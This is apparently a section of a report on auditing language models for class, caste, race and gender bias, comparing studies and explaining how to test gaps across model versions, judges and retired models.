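When the prompts included a district, men's average advantage fell from 60.1% to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies less on gender when it knows where the user lives, but age could also explain the change. The 23,310 district prompts equal 777 districts × 2 genders × 5 levels of education × 3 employment categories, which leaves room for only one age. The prompts without districts covered 13 ages from 18 to 70, and the gender gap was largest among the oldest users. (The paper's text assigns the fixed age to the caste prompts, but its own table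 contradicts this.)

Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found little effect of caste in GPT-4o's explanations. The results may differ because their profiles stated the student's income, so the model did not have to guess it, whereas in IFAAB caste was one of the few clues to how much money the user had. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so this explanation needs a direct test in which the same financial question appears with and without a stated income.

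### Different definitions of class

| Study | Sign of class | Persona's role | What the model gave people of higher class or caste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Net worth, in a profile or emails | User | Dearer flights and insurance |
| Chen and colleagues | Household income bracket | User | Dearer, less visited restaurants |
| Gupta and colleagues | High, middle or low income | Student | More complex explanations |
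| Shailya and colleagues | High, moderate or low financial background | User | More prestigious universities |
| Mahajan | Official caste category | User | Higher estimates of resources |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Fee waiver, parents' education, postcode and school | Applicant | Fewer admissions for equal results |

These differences make comparing the sizes of the effects risky. A user with capital gains of $847,000 and one with wages of $31,400 are much further apart in income than most pairs of real users. A label such as "low income" gives no amount, so different models may associate it with different amounts. A fee waiver shows that an applicant has little money, but it is also part of a system meant to help such applicants, which may itself make a model more lenient.

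Nearly all these audits use the same wording for richer and poorer users, apart from the stated details, but real users may word their prompts differently. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana et al., 2025) examines how socio-economic status affects people's interactions with language technology. An audit that changes only a persona's income label misses any difference in what people ask or how they write, so finding no gap would not show that richer and poorer people get equally useful answers.

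Auditors can instead collect requests from real people. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the economist Taha Choukhmane and three colleagues had 1,000 US adults describe their finances and write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, according to SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026).

Real requests, like past conversations, differ in topic as well as class, but a crossed design can separate these effects. The auditor collects requests from people of different classes and sends each one several times, with a different stated income each time. Comparing responses to the same request shows the effect of stated income, and comparing responses to different requests at the same stated income shows the effect of what people ask and how they write.

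### Why advice and admissions differ

The contrast between advice and judgement is clearest in the two university studies. Mistral recommended much less prestigious universities to poorer students, yet it was more likely to admit applicants with a fee waiver. Both studies tested small versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1, so differences between model families are unlikely to fully explain the contrast.

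The same association can lead to both results. If a model associates having little money with having had fewer opportunities, it may treat this as a limit on what the person can afford or achieve when giving advice, and suggest a safer choice. When deciding on college admissions, it may treat it as an obstacle the person has overcome, and give more credit for the same grades. The models' explanations of their admissions decisions are consistent with this. They mentioned whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college in 66.8% of cases, and the postcode in only 5.1%. However, such explanations do not prove what caused a decision, and neither study tested both roles on the same people.

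The adviser also had less information. Its basic prompt included no grades, while the admissions officer's prompt included a full set of academic results. If the adviser's prompt had included excellent grades, it might also have recommended better universities.

Models do not always favour disadvantaged groups. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, had models shortlist résumés from a pool with equal proportions of different caste groups, and the models chose people from marginalised castes only 16% of the time. One possible reason these results differ from those for admissions is that admissions officers have an established practice of considering hardship, while employers usually do not.

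When a chatbot discourages poor students from applying to a selective university but an admissions model treats them leniently, those who follow the chatbot's advice cannot benefit from the leniency. An auditor can test for this pattern with two prompts that describe the same student, grades and university. One asks on the student's behalf whether to apply, and the other asks the model, acting as the university's admissions officer, whether to admit the student. Repeating both prompts with a richer version of the student would show whether class changes the two answers in opposite directions.

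## Comparing results across model versions

Developers replace their models every few months, so an audit may describe a model that few people still use. Repeating the audit on newer models can show whether a gap between groups has shrunk, grown or changed direction. But the prompts, settings or scoring may also have changed, and the auditor has to rule out these changes before attributing a different result to the model.

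### The same applications on 14 models

Gao and colleagues gave their hiring test to 14 models from eight developers. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 job postings, which made 24,024 pairs, and used the same prompt for every model. A positive gap in the table favours White-sounding names. (The table corrects the paper's release dates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.)

| Model | Released | Share of "yes" answers | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
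|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec. 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug. 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
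| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug. 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct. 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov. 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb. 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

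Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-sounding names, and the other four showed no significant gap. After a strict correction for testing 14 models, seven of those nine results remained significant.

Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap in percentage points, but GPT-3.5-turbo has a larger gap in odds. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 8% of candidates with White-sounding names and 10% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.12 points. The odds of a "yes" were therefore about 1.3 times as high for the White-sounding names. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds were about 1.13 times as high for the Black-sounding names.

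A model can respond to names and still have a gap near zero. GPT-5.4 mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its gap is small because the answers favoured the White-sounding name in 871 of these pairs and the Black-sounding name in 904. Gao and colleagues did not send identical prompts twice, so nobody can tell how many of these differences were random.

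The results for GPT-oss-120b call for particular caution. Its answer was "yes" for 13% of candidates in this test but 45% in a parallel test of gender. The gender test used a larger set of profiles, but the paper does not explain why the rates differ so much.

### Whether later training reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that *post-training*, the final stage of training, explains the pattern. They propose that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White applicants from its training text, that post-training in 2024 pushed models too far the other way, and that better methods then brought them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14.

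The evidence for it is limited because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so any peculiarity of that model would look like a feature of its whole generation. Gaebler and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates higher when it saw full applications, so even this model did not favour White candidates on every hiring task.

The "2023" model that Gao and colleagues tested may be a snapshot from January 2024. They don't name the snapshot. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced that the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" would move from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. OpenRouter, one of the three services they used to access models, lists the January 2024 snapshot with a release date of 28 May 2023, the same month that Gao and colleagues give in their table.

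The two versions can behave quite differently. In the salary audit by Geiger and colleagues, the June 2023 version recommended $4,321 more on average when the employee asked than when the employer did. For the January 2024 version, the difference was $13,369.

Among the later models, size, developer and release date vary together. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B less than five months apart, and their gaps were −3.01 and −0.16. The larger model is also newer, so either its size or its training could explain the difference. The later models show no general trend towards neutrality. GLM-5.1, the newest of the 14, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names.

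Gao and colleagues also note a correlation between the race and gender gaps, which they consider consistent with a common cause in post-training. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other 12 models with gender results significantly favoured women. The correlation calculated from the paper's tables is about 0.3 across all 13 models, but about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, favoured women by 5.80 points but had no significant racial gap.

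The developer of OLMo 2 publishes the weights from each stage of training, so an auditor could test the post-training explanation directly by giving the model from each stage the same prompt pairs. Models follow instructions poorly before post-training, so the auditor should compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word instead of asking for a written answer.

### Bias in invented people

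Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, found a different pattern. They asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They repeated the request until they had 10,000 profiles per model, then measured how closely the traits went together using Cramér's V:

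V = √{ χ² / [n × min(k − 1, r − 1)] }

Here n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories for the two traits, such as six ethnic groups and three social classes. The χ² statistic measures how far the profiles differ from what would be expected if the traits were unrelated. The researchers rescaled V to make scores comparable across pairs of traits with different numbers of categories. They call any score above 1 "very high" bias.

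| Link between traits | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and social class | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Ethnicity and education | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Ethnicity and occupation | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Average of all 16 links | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The average fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then rose in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Not every newer model was worse, since GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, averaged 0.71, the same as GPT-4.

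Part of the rise could come from how the researchers grouped the answers. GPT-3.5 used 42 labels for ethnicity and GPT-5 used 1,128. GPT-5 sorted all of these labels into the same six groups, and people then checked the sorting. The right score is also unclear, because ethnicity and education are related in many real populations.

The two studies need not conflict, because they measure different things. In the persona study, the model chooses a person's ethnicity and class. In the hiring test, the auditor fixes the education and work history, and the model only decides whether to interview the candidate. A model could make most of its invented Black people working-class and still treat Greg and Jamal equally when both have the same diploma. Abdullah X's study likewise found strong associations between surnames and status, but these hardly affected decisions.

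Cramér's V also shows how strong an association is but not which way it runs. If one model linked White people with the upper class and its successor linked Black people with it equally strongly, both would get the same score. In a hiring test, such a reversal would change the sign of the gap. The two studies also have only one model in common, GPT-3.5.

### Testing a change between two versions

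To attribute a change to the model, the auditor should send the same prompts to the old and new snapshots in the same week, in random order, and read the answers with the same code. Geiger and colleagues ran all four of their versions within 24 hours. When the employee asked, every version recommended more for "he" than for "she", by $783 to $1,324 on average. Overall, GPT-4o's recommendations were at least $20,000 higher than the oldest version's. Such overall shifts can be far larger than the gap between groups, so the auditor should calculate the gap within each version before comparing versions.

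A common mistake is to compare p-values. In the hiring audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a significant gap (−0.37) and Claude 3 Haiku did not (−0.35), although the two gaps are practically equal. The right test is whether the difference between the gaps is larger than chance would explain:

change = average over pairs of { [Y_new(A) − Y_new(B)] − [Y_old(A) − Y_old(B)] }

Y_new and Y_old are the outcomes from the new and old models, and A and B are the two cues. With every answer saved, the auditor can compute this difference for each pair and bootstrap it by job posting.

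Readers who have only the published table can still approximate the interval. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o mini, the gap changed by −0.61 − 2.12 = −2.73 points. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the two standard errors are:

GPT-3.5-turbo: (2.43 − 1.82) / 3.92 = 0.156

GPT-4o mini: (−0.35 + 0.87) / 3.92 = 0.133

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is √(0.156² + 0.133²) = 0.205, and the 95% interval is −2.73 ± 1.96 × 0.205, or from −3.13 to −2.33 points. Both models judged the same pairs, so their errors may be correlated. Even in the worst case, the standard error would be 0.156 + 0.133 = 0.289 and the interval would run from −3.30 to −2.16, so the two models clearly differ on this test.

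The change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini is less certain. The gap moved 0.47 points towards zero, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.90. This interval barely excludes a change of zero, and would include it after a correction for comparing many pairs of models. Even with 24,024 matched pairs per model, the audit would usually detect a change between these two models only if it were at least about 0.62 points.

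These intervals account for variation across job postings but not across prompt wordings. Gao and colleagues used only one wording, and the gap might have changed by a different amount with another. An auditor who wants to describe a general change between versions should repeat the comparison with several wordings and tasks.

An open-weight model can serve as an *anchor*, a reference model that the auditor runs again in every round. Its weights do not change, so its gap should stay the same apart from random variation. If the gap changes more than that, something in the prompts, software or scoring has probably changed. A model that accepts everyone would be useless as an anchor, because its gap could stay at zero even when the setup changes. An anchor also cannot reveal a change at a commercial provider, so the auditor needs the endpoint tests described earlier to detect one.

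If the old commercial model is no longer available, the auditor has to compare new answers with saved ones. The auditor can then treat a shift in the anchor model's gap as a sign that a change in the software may have affected the results. Subtracting that shift from the change in the commercial model's gap is less useful, because it adds the anchor's random error to the result and a change in the software may affect the two models differently.

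### Retired models and published prompts

Providers eventually withdraw old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. A later version lists 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. After 14 January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat the five-model comparison by Cao and colleagues through the standard API. Of the three OpenAI models with results of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14, only GPT-5.4 mini will still be available.

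OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but its list shows only three months for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1. Auditors can look up a model's planned shutdown date through the API. They should run the old and new models together as soon as the new one is released, instead of waiting for a retirement notice.

Publishing an audit's prompts lets others repeat it, but later models may be trained on them. A developer might train on the prompts deliberately, or collect them from the web along with papers that discuss the right answers. Either could reduce the gap on those prompts without changing how the model treats real applicants. The names pose a similar problem. Gao and colleagues took theirs from the lists in the two employer experiments, and the training data for newer models may include a great deal of text about Lakisha and Jamal as examples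 of discrimination.

An auditor can check whether a model has learned the published prompts by keeping other prompts private and comparing the gap between groups on the two sets. If the gap shrinks between versions only on the published prompts, the newer version has probably learned them. The two sets must come from the same templates and use equally recognisable names. The private prompts stay private only if the provider does not train on API requests, which the auditor should check in the terms of service.

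### New default settings

A new version may reason by default before it answers, even if the old one did not. Reasoning can change the gap between groups, as Vohra and Ravikiran found with hiring ratings. Gao and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 mini, which makes it more comparable with GPT-4o mini but may not match how people use it.

The auditor can run the new model both with reasoning off and with its default settings. The first run comes closer to isolating the change in the model, while the second shows the change that users experience if they switch versions without changing the settings. Differences in temperature can also affect the comparison. GPT-5 accepted only a temperature of 1, so Cao and colleagues used that value for all 12 models.

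### When the judge changes

When an audit uses a model judge, switching to a newer version of the judge can change the result even if the audited model stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, each three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer judge.

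| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Judges from the same developer became stricter in one update and more lenient in another, so an auditor cannot predict which way an update will shift scores. Checking a judge's correlation with human markers would not reveal these shifts. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest gave scores 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Access to Claude Sonnet 4 also ended during the study, after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark a second set in English.

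The essays came without information about the writers' ethnicity or class, so the study cannot show whether changing the judge alters a gap between groups. If the new judge lowers every score by 133 points, the gap stays the same. However, on two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were relatively harsher on better essays, which narrows the range of scores. In an invented example, if the old judge averages 700 for answers to Greg and 660 for answers to Jamal, and the new judge averages 600 and 580 for the same answers, the gap halves although the advice is identical.

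The safest solution is to save the answers from every model version and have one judge rescore them all in the same week. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one can rescore the old answers. An auditor who cannot rescore everything can keep a fixed set of answers and have each new judge score it. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. For a bias audit, the set must contain answers to both groups, and it will probably need to be larger, because a change in the gap is usually smaller than a change in the average.

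Published prompts are a risk for judges too, which may have seen the test material in training. Sunkavalli gave models the first 150 words of an essay and checked whether they could continue it from memory, using newly generated essays for comparison. None of the models showed signs of having memorised the essays, although Sunkavalli calls this a weak test. The test also needs long texts, so it would not work on a two-sentence question about salary.

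### Tests that developers repeat

Developers have access to their old models, so they could publish the most consistent series of results. OpenAI and Anthropic both repeat some fairness tests in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's name test lets outsiders compare its models on gender stereotypes, but not on ethnicity or class. The test uses GPT-4o as its judge, and outsiders will lose access to it once it leaves the API.

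In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models perform similarly to earlier ones on bias and integrity. The card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. Some scenes do not contain the answer, and a model loses marks if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of "unknown".

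BBQ includes questions about ethnicity and socio-economic status, and anyone can run it on any company's models. But it has been public since 2021, so the questions may be in newer models' training data. BBQ also doesn't measure whether a model gives Black and White users different advice, because it only tests whether the model assumes a stereotype about people in a story.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models, including competitors' models, on political even-handedness. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 instead of Claude grade the responses to 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral reply that had not done what the user asked. Changing the grader can therefore affect some models' scores more than others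 and alter a comparison between companies.

None of these tests shows whether the gap between Black and White users, or between richer and poorer users, has changed from one release to the next. A developer could measure this by running the same matched prompts on the old and new models before each release. It could then publish both gaps, the uncertainty interval for the change, and the models' answers. Outside auditors could repeat the comparison while both models remained available.
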